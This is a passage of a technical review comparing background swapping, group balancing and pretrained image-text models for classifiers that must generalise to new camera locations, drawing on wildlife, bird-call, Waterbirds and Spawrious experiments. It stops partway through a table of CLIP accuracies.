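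In the model of Gao and colleagues, a network uses the number of trees in a photograph, even though the habitat is also visible, because each photograph shows the habitat imperfectly. The number of trees helps to identify the camera, and the network can then use what it learned about the habitat there. This works well for cameras in the training data but not for new ones.

### Three results for a linear model

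The simplified model predicts a number $y$, which depends on the object and the habitat, instead of a class. Each location has $p$ background values, of which $k$ describe the habitat and the rest are spurious. These values vary between locations with variance $\tau^2$, and photographs from one location vary around that location's values with variance $\sigma^2$. The ratio $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ is large when photographs from the same location look much alike. The model's weights are fitted by least squares to unlimited photographs from $D$ locations.

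The excess error $E$ is the average squared error at new locations minus that of the best possible linear model. It is given here as a fraction of the variance that the habitat contributes to $y$.

**No swapping.** If there are fewer locations than background values, the expected excess error is at least

$$E_{\text{none}} \ge \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right)$$

With $D$ locations, the program can learn about at most $D$ independent combinations of the $p$ background values. On average, it misses a share $1 - D/p$ of the habitat's effect. Ordinary augmentation, such as flipping the images, does not change this bound.

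**Randomising only the spurious values.** Now the program only has to learn the $k$ habitat values, and the expected excess error is at most

$$E_{\text{spurious}} \le \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{1}{D}\left(1 + \frac{2(k+2)\log(4Dk)}{(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$$

Here $r$ is any number between 0 and 1 for which $D > 2(k+2)\log(4Dk)/(1-r)^2$. The bound shrinks as $\log D / D$ and doesn't depend on the number of spurious values.

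**Randomising the whole background.** The program gives every background value a weight of zero, so the excess error is the same for any number of locations:

$$E_{\text{all}} = \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

For their simulations, Gao and colleagues chose a variance ratio of 10, with 5 useful and 500 spurious background values. The formulas then give these figures:

| Locations | No swapping (at least) | Only spurious values randomised (at most) | Whole background randomised |
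|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.82 | no guarantee | 0.91 |
| 150 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 250 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

Even the best possible model has an error of 0.09, because the photographs show the habitat imperfectly. Adding 0.91 brings the total to 1, so a model trained on fully random backgrounds gets no benefit from the habitat. Without swapping, the lower bound doesn't fall to 0.1 until there are about 450 locations.

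The guarantee for randomising only the spurious values starts at 108 locations with these settings. This threshold comes from the proof, and the method itself should work with fewer locations. A rough calculation (not from the paper) that puts typical values into the exact formula behind the bound gives an excess error well below 0.01 at 50 locations. The method also kept a substantial lead in simulations outside the range that the proofs cover.

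The figures depend on strong assumptions. The training locations and the new ones must come at random from the same pool, which excludes cases such as an elephant in Guatemala. The background values must be independent and normally distributed, whereas many details of a real scene occur together. It must also be possible to change the spurious values without affecting the habitat, which is hard to do when editing a photograph. The second result also requires a variance ratio above 1. Since nobody knows how many independent values describe a real background, a survey team can't use the formulas to work out how many cameras it needs.

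### Tests with wildlife cameras and bird calls

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on iWildCam, training on 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras and testing on photographs from other cameras. The photographs include 48,021 without an animal, which provide backgrounds with no hole to fill. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) reports that up to 70% of the photographs at a location can be empty ones caused by wind and other false triggers.

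The researchers compared two ways of choosing the new background. The first used any empty photograph in the training set, and the second used only empty photographs from cameras that had recorded the same species. Under the second method, an elephant's new background could come from another Kenyan camera that had recorded elephants, but not from a forest camera that never had.

They did the same with 4,897 five-second sound clips of 31 bird species, recorded by nine microphones for training and three for testing. The network received each clip as a spectrogram, a picture of how the pitches in a sound change over time. The program cut out the part containing the call and pasted it onto a recording without birds, either from any region or from the same one (Hawaii, the south-western Amazon or the north-eastern United States). It also varied the spectrogram's colours to imitate different microphone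 settings.

The scores are macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the precision $P$, which is the share of predictions of that species that are correct, with the recall $R$, which is the share of its examples that the network finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The macro score is the average over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Here it is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Familiar microphones | New microphones |
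|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swapping | 46.5 | 30.2 | 70.0 | 27.8 |
| Any background | 47.1 | 34.7 | 76.0 | 33.7 |
| Background from a camera that had recorded the species, or from the same region | 50.2 | 36.5 | 75.6 | 37.8 |

Keeping the habitat added 1.8 points at new cameras and 4.1 at new microphones. Both differences are nearly three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The larger effect for bird calls makes sense because the three regions have almost no species in common, so background sounds that reveal the region rule out most of the wrong answers.

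However, swapping in random backgrounds accounted for most of the improvement, with 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained at new cameras and 5.9 of the 10.0 at new microphones. The gap between familiar and new cameras also remained large, at 13.7 points with the best method and 16.3 without swapping.

For the bird calls, Gao and colleagues checked whether recordings from the new microphones were simply harder to classify. They trained a network on 365 clips from the three test microphones and tested it on other clips from the same microphones. It scored 51.9, compared with 23.9 for a network trained on 2,089 clips from the nine original microphones. The smaller set was therefore more useful for training, partly because its mix of species also matched the test clips.

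On wildlife photographs, methods designed to make a network's features the same at all locations did no better than standard training. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, trains a network to learn features that work with the same final layer at every location. It scored 27.8 at new cameras.

The principle also worked where the spurious feature was not a background. In microscope slides of tissue, stain colour differs between hospitals. Varying only this colour raised tumour detection accuracy at a new hospital from 65.2% to 90.5%, although the training slides came from just three hospitals. The best ordinary augmentation reached 75.3%.

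### Why random backgrounds still helped

In the linear model, randomising the whole background gives the highest error whatever the number of locations, but in the experiments it clearly beat standard training. Three differences between the model and the experiments could explain this discrepancy.

The model assumes unlimited photographs, but iWildCam averages only 337 photographs with animals per camera, and the bird dataset has 232 clips per microphone. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 5,000 examples in total, randomising the whole background beat standard training when there were few locations and fell behind only when there were many. With so few examples, changing the backgrounds probably helps by making memorisation harder. The results for RandAugment, a standard set of random image edits, support this explanation. The edits should be useless with unlimited photographs, but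 they raised the score at new cameras from 30.2 to 33.3.

The program also didn't swap every background. The researchers tuned the probability of a swap between 0.5 and 0.9, so the network still saw many animals in their real habitat. In the linear model with very many locations, swapping a share $q$ of the backgrounds gives an excess error of $q^2\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$. The excess error is 0.23 when half the backgrounds are swapped and 0.91 when all of them are. Partial swapping helps explain why random backgrounds did little harm, but it can hardly explain an improvement.

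Finally, the linear model receives the object's features as separate numbers, so with unlimited data it always finds the right weights for them, whatever happens to the background. A real network has to find the animal among the pixels, and it may rely on the scene instead. Swapping backgrounds teaches the network which pixels matter, and the linear model doesn't capture this benefit. This may well be the most important of the three differences, but the experiments don't measure their effects separately.

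### Choosing which backgrounds to allow

The rule for iWildCam removes differences in how often a species appears at each camera, but keeps information about which cameras it appears at. Suppose foxes and deer both live around two cameras, but foxes are far more common at the second. Under the rule, the program can paste either species onto either camera's background, so recognising the second camera no longer helps the classifier predict "fox". If instead deer never appeared at the second camera, the program would never paste one there, and that background would remain evidence against a deer.

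This is sensible only if the deer are really absent. If a species visits one in ten of the locations in its habitat, there is a 12% chance that 20 cameras will all miss it. The rule then treats a chance gap in the data as a fact about the habitat. Waterbirds without its minority images is an extreme case, because the rule would never put a waterbird on land. A developer has to use knowledge of the subject to judge whether a missing combination is impossible or just wasn't sampled.

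The rule also does little for a species that only one camera has recorded. The program can paste the animal only onto other photographs from that camera, so the scene still predicts the species.

Coarser habitat information may be enough. When Gao and colleagues allowed any background from the same country, the score at new cameras was 36.7, almost the same as the 36.5 they got using the species records. They knew the approximate position of only about half the cameras and treated the rest as one group. Grouping cameras by country or habitat type could therefore replace the species records where these are sparse, or where a species has been seen at only one camera.

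Some classifiers may need little habitat information from the picture. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a regional model that classifies images cropped to the animal. On datasets unlike its training data, it identified the species correctly in 90.1% of images, with little variation between desert, savanna and woodland (89.4% to 91.3%). This suggests that it doesn't depend on the background of any one habitat. But choosing a regional model already rules out species from other parts of the world, which is probably much of how habitat information helps in a global collection like iWildCam.

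There is also less habitat information to lose within a single park. Mesnage and colleagues used photographs from Snapshot Serengeti, a wildlife-camera project in Tanzania, to train a detector to locate and identify animals. They randomly assigned 80% of the locations to training and 20% to testing, and repeated this ten times. They then pasted animals from the training locations onto empty photographs from the test locations, without regard to species. With 500 real and 500 pasted images per species, the detector's score at the test locations rose by 8 ± 2%.

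Because the detector had trained on the test scenes, this result applies to places where a team already has some empty photographs. Teams often do, since a new camera soon produces them. The benefit was uneven, and eight species, including elephants and hippopotamuses, scored substantially lower with pasting. Pasting helped when there were only one or two real images per species but seemed to do harm when there were four or eight.

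Later work still uses the species rule. *Connect Later* (2024), for example, applies it when adapting pretrained networks to iWildCam. *D-GAP* (2025) objects that such methods are hard to transfer to new datasets because they need masks and expert knowledge. Masks are the smaller obstacle for wildlife photographs, since automatic detection and segmentation produced those for iWildCam. Deciding which background information will still be reliable at a new location is harder to automate.

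### Later work on the number of locations

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study how many locations are needed, without assuming a linear model. They ask what share of new locations will have an error above a chosen limit. An average can hide such failures. For example, an average error of 25% could mean no errors at three quarters of the locations and only errors at the rest.

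Their answer depends on how flexible the classifier is across locations. They measure this with the domain shattering dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of locations that meets the following condition: however someone divides the set in two, at least one of the rules available to the classifier does well at every location in the first part and badly at every location in the second. If $d$ is large, success at some locations is weak evidence of success at others. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the share of new locations above the error limit is at most of the order of

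$$\frac{d\log^2 D + \log(1/\delta)}{D}$$

Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so the formula can't be improved much in general. Doubling the number of locations roughly halves the share of new places above the limit. If 200 locations left 10% above it, 400 would leave somewhat more than 5%. But the formula has an unspecified constant, and $d$ is unknown for a real network, so we can't use it to calculate how many cameras a particular project needs either.

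Each location needs enough photographs to estimate the error of every available rule there, and this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of locations. Once a team has that many, more photographs from the same locations don't improve the guarantee. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (2020) had already separated the number of locations from the number of photographs per location. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) derives how many photographs each location needs as a function of the number of locations, but does not test the result.

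The guarantee applies to a training method that minimises the error at the worst training location, much as group DRO minimises the largest group loss. Standard training can fail even with many locations. Suppose one rule is wrong 30% of the time at every location, while another is always right at half the locations and wrong 50% of the time at the rest. Standard training selects the second rule because its average error is only 25%, even though, with two classes, it does no better than guessing at half the locations. The guarantee also assumes that some available rule works reasonably well at every location.

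Experiments broadly support the idea that variety matters. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on one, two, three or six sources of images. The sources differed in things like visual style, and the set of six included artificial mixtures of the others. More sources generally reduced the difference between the error on a new source and the average training error, but the trend was erratic when the new source was photographs and weak when it was clip art. This difference is also an imperfect measure, because it shrinks if the training error rises, even when the classifier is no better on the new source.

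In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), robots learned tasks from human demonstrations. For about the same total number of demonstrations, they coped better with new surroundings when the demonstrations came from more environments. The effect was clearest when the researchers increased the variety of environments and objects together. A robot's task is different from naming an animal, but the result is what we would expect from the theory if a fixed number of examples can be spread across more places or concentrated in fewer.

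## Experiments that compare more examples with more varied backgrounds

A team with few photographs of a rare animal can try to get more examples or put the ones it has against more backgrounds. *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (Beery, Liu and colleagues, 2019) came closest to testing these options against each other. Later studies on Waterbirds and similar datasets compare background swapping with methods that balance the groups, but they give each method different labels.

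### Forty-four deer

The researchers trained on photographs from the wildlife cameras in the 2018 study of new locations. Only 44 of the 13,553 training images showed deer. The original test set had no deer at new cameras, so they added about 16,000 photographs from 65 other cameras, including about 6,000 of deer. They cropped every photograph to the animal, leaving only a narrow border of background. They also pretrained the network on a version of ImageNet without animals, so it hadn't learned what deer look like.

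With only the 44 deer to learn from, the network misclassified 29.3% of deer at familiar cameras and 77.7% at new ones. The researchers then added 100,000 deer images to the training set in several ways:

| Added images | New deer? | New surroundings? | Deer misclassified at new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | 77.7% |
| The 44 photographs, repeated | no | no | more than with no added images |
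| The 44 deer, cut out and pasted onto empty scenes | no | yes | far fewer |
| Simulated deer in a simulated forest | yes | yes | 44–47%, slightly fewer than with pasting |
| Half pasted, half simulated | yes | yes | 36% |

The mixture of pasted and simulated deer reduced errors on deer at new cameras by 54%, while the error on other species rose by less than 2%.

Repeating and pasting make the fairest comparison because both add 100,000 images of the same 44 animals and make deer equally common in training. The large difference in their results must therefore come from the surroundings or from the pasting itself. Beery and colleagues attribute the poor result of repeating to overfitting, which fits the earlier argument about memorised copies.

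But repeating a photograph is a weak way to add examples. None of the training sets contained additional photographs of real deer, so the experiment shows that new surroundings help more than copies, but it did not test whether they help more than new photographs.

### The number and variety of simulated deer

The simulated deer came from a video-game engine. The researchers placed animated models of deer in a detailed forest, varied their poses and the position of the sun, and imitated a camera's flash at night, including the shine of the animals' eyes. They also varied the number of images:

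| Simulated deer added | Reduction in deer error at new cameras | Remaining deer error | Increase in error on other species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 28% | about 56% | under 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 39% | about 47% | under 0.5% |
| 1.4 million | 88% | about 9% | 13% |

The first 120 images removed more errors than the next 99,880. Part of the large gain at 1.4 million comes from the classifier predicting "deer" too readily, because deer then make up 99% of the training set. If the 13% increase is relative, like the other percentages, the error on other species rises by about 4 points while the error on deer falls by 68 points. Using 1.4 million images then reduces the total number of errors only where deer make up more than about 6% of the animals.

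Variety mattered even when the number of images stayed at 100,000. Adding only daytime images or only night images lowered the deer error at new cameras by about 20%, while an even mixture lowered it by about 40%. In a separate test with a fixed number of daytime images, the error was lowest when pose, lighting and the model of deer all varied. These comparisons concern the appearance of the deer and the light more than the type of background.

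A network trained on 100,000 simulated deer and no real deer misclassified 68.6% of deer at new cameras, compared with 77.7% for a network trained on only 44 real deer. A network trained on both sets misclassified 44.1%.

At familiar cameras, however, adding simulated deer raised the deer error from 29.3% to 52.1%, while pasting lowered it to 6%. Deer there tended to return to the same spots, so nearly every test image resembled a training image, and a network that had memorised the 44 photographs could do fairly well. A developer who tested only at familiar cameras would have rejected the simulated images, although they removed more than a third of the errors at new cameras.

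### Empty scenes from the test cameras

Some of the empty scenes behind the pasted deer came from the test cameras, so these cameras were not entirely new to the network. Like the Serengeti result, this one applies to places where a team already has empty photographs, and it may overstate the benefit at cameras where the team has none.

The simulated forest contained no scenes from the test cameras, yet simulation worked slightly better than pasting. Exposure to those scenes therefore can't explain the benefit of simulation, though it could explain some of the benefit of pasting.

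It could also have introduced a new background cue. The researchers pasted only deer onto the empty scenes, so a network might learn that scenery from a test camera means "deer". This would lower the error on deer and raise it on other animals at the same cameras. With the mixture of pasted and simulated deer, the error on other animals at new cameras rose by less than 2%, so this probably didn't happen on a large scale. Pasting deer only onto scenes from the training cameras would have settled the question.

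### More realistic simulated deer

Beery and colleagues noticed that their network placed simulated and real deer in two almost separate clusters. Two later studies tried to bring the clusters together, which shows how much an added image's usefulness depends on its appearance.

In *Image-to-Image Translation of Synthetic Samples for Rare Classes*, Lanzini and Beery (2021) trained a network to recolour simulated deer so that they looked like photographs from the real cameras. The network learned from training photographs of all species, because 44 photographs of deer were too few. It hardly changed the texture of the fur. Adding 10,000 unaltered simulated deer lowered the error on deer at new cameras by 36%, and adding the recoloured ones lowered it by 48%. The recoloured images took on the look of various training cameras, so some of the gain may come from showing deer under more varied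 conditions.

Das, Bruintjes and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adaptation for Rare Classes Augmented with Synthetic Samples*, left the images alone and changed the training. In one version, a second small network tries to tell real deer from simulated ones by their features, while the main network learns features that make this difficult. In another, training adds the penalty

$$L = \frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2$$

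Here $C_S$ and $C_T$ describe how the network's $d$ outputs vary together in two sets of images, which differ only in that one uses simulated deer and the other repeats the real ones. The penalty is zero when $C_S = C_T$.

The first version correctly classified 83.6% of deer at new cameras with 8,000 simulated deer, and the second reached 82.5% with only 2,000. A standard network reached 67.4% with 10,000 simulated deer and 31.1% with none. Accuracy on other species barely changed. Das and colleagues appear to have chosen the number of simulated deer by accuracy on the test images, so the best figures are slightly inflated. Still, 2,000 well-matched images led to higher accuracy than 10,000 unmatched ones, so the number of added images is a poor measure of their value.

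### Background swapping and its rivals on Waterbirds

Roder and Schweighofer's study of Automated Background Swapping is the most direct recent comparison of background swapping with group balancing. They ran each method on Waterbirds five times with the 240 minority images in the training set and five times without them. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50.

| Training | Extra labels | With minority images | Without minority images |
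|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Standard, with heavy augmentation | none | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | background of every training image | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | backgrounds in the retraining set | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' loss | detailed mask for every training image | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | rough masks for 287 images | 93.0% | 92.2% |

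With the minority images, swapping is 2.3 points ahead of last-layer retraining. The standard deviation between runs is just under one point for each method, so the lead is probably not due to chance, but it is small compared with the effect of different training settings. Chang and colleagues' loss function had slightly higher average accuracy than swapping, at 95.7% compared with 95.0%.

Without the minority images, swapping backgrounds scores 13.1 points higher than the next best method, and the methods that balance the groups do worse than standard training. With no minority images to upweight, these methods can balance only the classes. Last-layer retraining may score so low because it fits a new final layer to images in which the background always matches the class.

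Roder and Schweighofer also repeated the comparison with a vision transformer. Swapping scored 90.8% with the minority images and 89.8% without them, but the scores for Chang and colleagues' loss fell to 78.5% and 45.5%. Roder and Schweighofer used a general recipe to adapt the settings to the transformer and did not retune each method, so unsuitable settings may explain some of this difference.

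More varied training images don't always help. The heavy augmentation combined random colour changes with mixup, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels according to area. It made no real difference to worst-group accuracy when the training set included the minority images, but halved it when they were left out. Accuracy on validation images was similar with and without heavy augmentation, so the network had still learned the task. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that the edits reinforce the background cue. CutMix could do so directly, because a rectangle of lake from a duck photograph counts towards "waterbird" even if it contains no part of the duck.

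### Dogs and vehicles in unfamiliar settings

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, generated the dog pictures that Janouskova and colleagues used to test cropping. They show the four breeds in six settings: desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain. The dataset has two kinds of task, each with three levels of difficulty:

- **One-to-one:** each breed has its own usual setting, and a small share of its training pictures show a setting common to all breeds. In the test, the usual settings change places between breeds.
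- **Many-to-many:** each breed appears equally often in two settings, which it shares with one other breed. In the test, the two pairs of breeds exchange settings.

In the original experiments, no method exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest version with a ResNet-50. Roder and Schweighofer obtained these worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

| Training | One-to-one, easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many, easy | Medium | Hard |
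|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1 | 34.5 | 71.7 | 81.1 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| With heavy augmentation | 31.6 | 11.3 | 25.9 | 50.9 | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.9 | 54.9 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.6 | 45.2 | 64.5 | 75.8 | 49.8 | 39.1 |
| Chang and colleagues' loss | 93.3 | 70.4 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 77.8 | 66.7 |
| Background swapping | 88.9 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 64.3 |

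Among these trained methods, swapping scored highest on four of the six tasks, but its lead was clearly larger than the variation between runs only on the easy many-to-many task. It did no better than standard training on the easy one-to-one task. On the hard many-to-many task, it came second, and its score varied by 6.6 points between runs. Heavy augmentation seriously hurt performance on all six tasks.

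The many-to-many tasks show why balancing the groups isn't enough. The training groups are already the same size, so weighting them equally changes nothing, and the background still narrows the possible breeds to two. Group DRO scored 3 to 4 points below standard training on these tasks. Swapping backgrounds scored 11 to 24 points above the best method without masks, because it puts dogs on backgrounds they never appear against in the dataset.

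Roder and Schweighofer's Spurious Vehicles is a similar dataset of generated pictures, showing sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. It has 4,096 images, half for training and validation and half for testing, and uses the many-to-many arrangement. A classifier that relied only on the setting would get every test image wrong, because it would always choose between the two wrong vehicles. Standard training came close to this, with 9.5% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO reached 4.8% and last-layer retraining 9.2%. Swapping with automatic masks and the loss of Chang and colleagues were practically tied, at 87.2% and 87.5%.

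On both datasets, the large difference is therefore between methods that separate the object from its background and methods that don't. Swapping has the advantage of needing fewer and rougher masks than the loss of Chang and colleagues, although for Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles the researchers obtained even these from SAM 3 rather than by hand.

All three datasets consist of pasted or generated pictures. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that such benchmarks often rank methods differently, and that the best methods on one can do poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the task. For wildlife cameras, the deer study is much closer to the task than any of these three datasets, though it is older and covers only one rare species.

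### Different labels and different tuning

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that methods often rely on slightly different assumptions about the available data, which makes them hard to compare. In the Waterbirds comparison, background swapping uses masks and group DRO uses background labels. Neither method can use the other's annotations, so the scores reflect both the method and the annotations it was given.

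Masks and background labels may take a similar amount of time to produce. One person drew the 287 rough masks in a little over four hours. At three seconds per image, a person could label the background of all 4,795 training images in about the same time. But the background labels help only if the dataset contains exceptions, meaning images whose background is unusual for their class.

Tuning also affects the ranking. Roder and Schweighofer used average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, so that no method would use background labels for this decision. This rule disadvantages group DRO, which is designed to improve accuracy on the worst group. They did use worst-group accuracy to choose other settings, so the comparison still depends on group labels. Published results that use group labels in validation are higher. *SAGE* lists 89.9% for group DRO and 92.9% for last-layer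 retraining, compared with the 82.2% and 90.7% that Roder and Schweighofer measured.

Validation labels made an even larger difference to two-stage retraining on CelebA. *SAGE* lists a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% when the labels were available and 40.6% when they were not.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) also compares methods, using the same optimiser and a fixed training time for each. Alavi swaps backgrounds using exact masks and adds a penalty when the prediction changes between two versions of an image. The study is a preprint, and AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs, design the experiments and write the text. Alavi reports reviewing all of this work, but the results need independent confirmation.

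| Source | Standard training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Background swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roder and Schweighofer | 74.9% | 82.2% | 90.7% | 93.0% |
| *SAGE* | 73.2% | 89.9% | 92.9% | not tested |
| Alavi | 74.1% | 86.3% | 92.2% | 94.0% |

Swapping leads last-layer retraining by about two points in both studies that compared them. But the 92.9% in *SAGE* nearly equals the 93.0% for swapping, so a developer who has minority images and can label them by background has little reason to prefer swapping on accuracy alone. The case for swapping is much stronger when there are no minority images, because its advantage is then far larger than any difference in tuning.

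Editing images to vary their backgrounds also helps only if the edits change the background. When Alavi used a text-guided image editor instead of exact masks, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 80.0%, only about 6 points higher than with standard training. Across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic filter had changed the type of background.

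### When one spurious cue replaces another

A classifier that improves on unusual backgrounds can get worse in other ways. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that reducing a network's reliance on one spurious cue can increase its reliance on another, even with methods designed to prevent this. They also found that watermarks affect the predictions of nearly every modern image model.

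UrbanCars is a dataset for studying several cues together. It has two classes of car, and both the background and a second object tend to match the class. The training set has 4,000 images of each class, so class imbalance can't explain the errors. In Alavi's tests on UrbanCars, two-stage retraining removed the accuracy gap for unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual second objects to 16.4 points. Worst-group accuracy still rose to 71.2%, from 20.0% with standard training. Training on images that varied both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 94.1%.

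Alavi explains this with a simplified model in which the network adds up the evidence from each cue. A cue that points to the right class with probability $p$ has strength $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the network classifies an image correctly if

$$s_{\text{object}} + \sum_{\text{usual cues}} s_j - \sum_{\text{unusual cues}} s_j > 0$$

Once training has made a cue uninformative, the cue no longer contributes to the network's score. Suppose the features of a bird point to the right class in 92% of images, the background in 95% and a watermark in 90%. Their strengths, measured as log-odds, are 2.4, 2.9 and 2.2. A duck on land with the watermark that usually goes with waterbirds scores 2.4 − 2.9 + 2.2 = 1.7, so the network classifies it correctly. If training removes the watermark as a cue, the score falls to −0.5 and the network misclassifies the duck, because the watermark no longer offsets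 the misleading background.

In this model, removing a cue during training never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, because that is the group where every remaining cue is misleading. A duck with an unusual background and an unusual watermark scores −2.7 at first and −0.5 without the watermark cue. If training removes the background cue instead, the duck scores 0.2 and the network gets all combinations right. Removing the strongest cue can therefore be enough, provided the object outweighs the remaining cues.

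The same pattern appeared when Alavi added watermarks to a version of Waterbirds. Varying only the backgrounds in training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was unusual from 97.3% to 93.5%. Varying only the watermarks raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8% and lowered accuracy on images where only the background was unusual from 91.9% to 86.2%. Varying both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

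These losses can occur without greater reliance on the remaining cue. In the model, the watermark cue keeps the same strength when training removes the background cue, but the network can no longer use the background, which indicated the correct class for those images. Greater reliance on the watermark would cause the same fall in accuracy. A developer could distinguish the two causes by changing only the watermark and measuring how much the network's output changes.

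Background swapping always carries this risk because it changes nothing inside the object's outline. If foxes are photographed mostly at night and deer mostly by day, a fox pasted into a new forest still has the grey tones of an infrared photograph. A comparison that measures only the background gap would not detect a network's reliance on those tones. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same criticism of tests that check only for known cues.

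### The missing equal-budget comparison

None of these experiments compares collecting more photographs to varying the backgrounds on the same budget. The deer study compares pasting to using copies, and the Waterbirds studies compare swapping to ways of reusing a fixed set of images. The robot experiments held the total number of demonstrations roughly constant while varying the number of environments, but for a different kind of task.

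A fair test would start with the 44 deer and allow the same number of working hours for each of three options:

1. Collect and label more photographs of deer from the original cameras.
2. Collect and label photographs of deer from additional cameras.
3. Outline the existing deer and paste them onto empty scenes from the original cameras.

Each option should use the same network, number of tuning attempts and validation images. The test should use real photographs from cameras that supplied neither animals nor empty scenes to any training set, and researchers should report errors on other species as well as on deer. Repeating the experiment with different budgets would show whether pasting mainly replaces the first few hundred photographs or still helps when a team has thousands.

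Much of the data already exists. Lanzini and Beery count 5,474 deer images in the full collection from 140 cameras, so researchers could divide those cameras between training and testing. They would have to divide them carefully, because deer are far more common at some cameras than at others. Otherwise, a few cameras could supply most of the new photographs, and the second option would add many deer photographs but few new places.

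## Whether large pretrained models depend less on backgrounds

A developer could replace the classifier with a general model trained on images and text from the web, instead of collecting or editing photographs. The model's training images probably include ducks on lawns and in car parks as well as on lakes. But most ducks in web photographs are on water too, so water may still be a cue in the larger training set.

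### How an image-text model classifies without task training

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers $v$, and the other does the same for a text. Training makes the two lists similar for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar for an image and someone else's caption. To classify a picture, a developer writes a short text for each class, called a prompt, such as "a photo of a landbird". The program turns the prompts into lists $u_1, \dots, u_C$ and chooses the class whose list points in the most similar direction to the image's:

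$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \frac{v^\top u_i}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert u_i \rVert}$$

This is called zero-shot classification, because it needs no training images for the task.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE: Spuriousness-Aware Guided Prompt Exploration*, explain how the background can still affect the result. This method is different from the image-generation method *SAGE* described earlier. Captions often name only the main subject. If most pictures captioned "a photo of a landbird" also show land, the model learns to match that text to land scenes as well as to landbirds. A photo of a duck in a forest may then match "landbird" better than "waterbird".

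### Results on Waterbirds and Spawrious

In their June 2026 study, Roder and Schweighofer compared three general models with the trained classifiers. The first was a large open version of CLIP, trained on about two billion image-text pairs. The second was SAM 3, which they used as a classifier by giving it the class names and choosing the class whose outlines covered the largest area. The third was Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which reasons before answering written questions about images. Its prompt included the sentence "Ignore the background for your answer."

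The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The last row gives the highest score of any trained classifier on each task.

| Classifier | Waterbirds | One-to-one, easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31.5 | 79.6 | 90.3 | 79.6 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 79.9 |
| SAM 3 | 38.0 | 59.9 | 51.4 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 51.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.6 | 72.8 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 85.7 | 81.8 | 73.8 |
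| Best trained classifier | 93.0 | 93.3 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 66.7 |

On Waterbirds, all three models did worse than a ResNet-50 with standard training (74.9%). CLIP scored slightly below the ResNet-50 trained without minority images (33.4%). Qwen3-VL did much better than the other two, but Roder and Schweighofer report that its performance dropped significantly without the instruction to ignore the background. They give no figure for the drop.

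On Spawrious, CLIP outperformed every trained classifier on three of the six tasks, by 9 to 18 points, and so did Qwen3-VL, by smaller margins. Roder and Schweighofer suggest this is because dogs are common in web photographs and because these breeds have no strong link to particular settings there. A corgi may appear on a beach or in snow, whereas waterbirds spend much of their time on water. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

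The design of Spawrious also favours models that were not trained on it. The trained classifiers learn a misleading link between breed and setting from the training images, which CLIP never sees. CLIP's scores differ between tasks only because the test images pair breeds with different settings. The Spawrious results therefore suggest that CLIP had few wrong associations for these dogs, which is a weaker claim than saying it ignores backgrounds.

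SAM 3 and Qwen3-VL, the newest models in these tests, date from late 2025. Their scores can't be assumed to apply to models released in 2026.

### How much the prompts matter

Other tests of CLIP on Waterbirds gave very different results. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports these accuracies for OpenAI's original version:

| | Water background | Land background |
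|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

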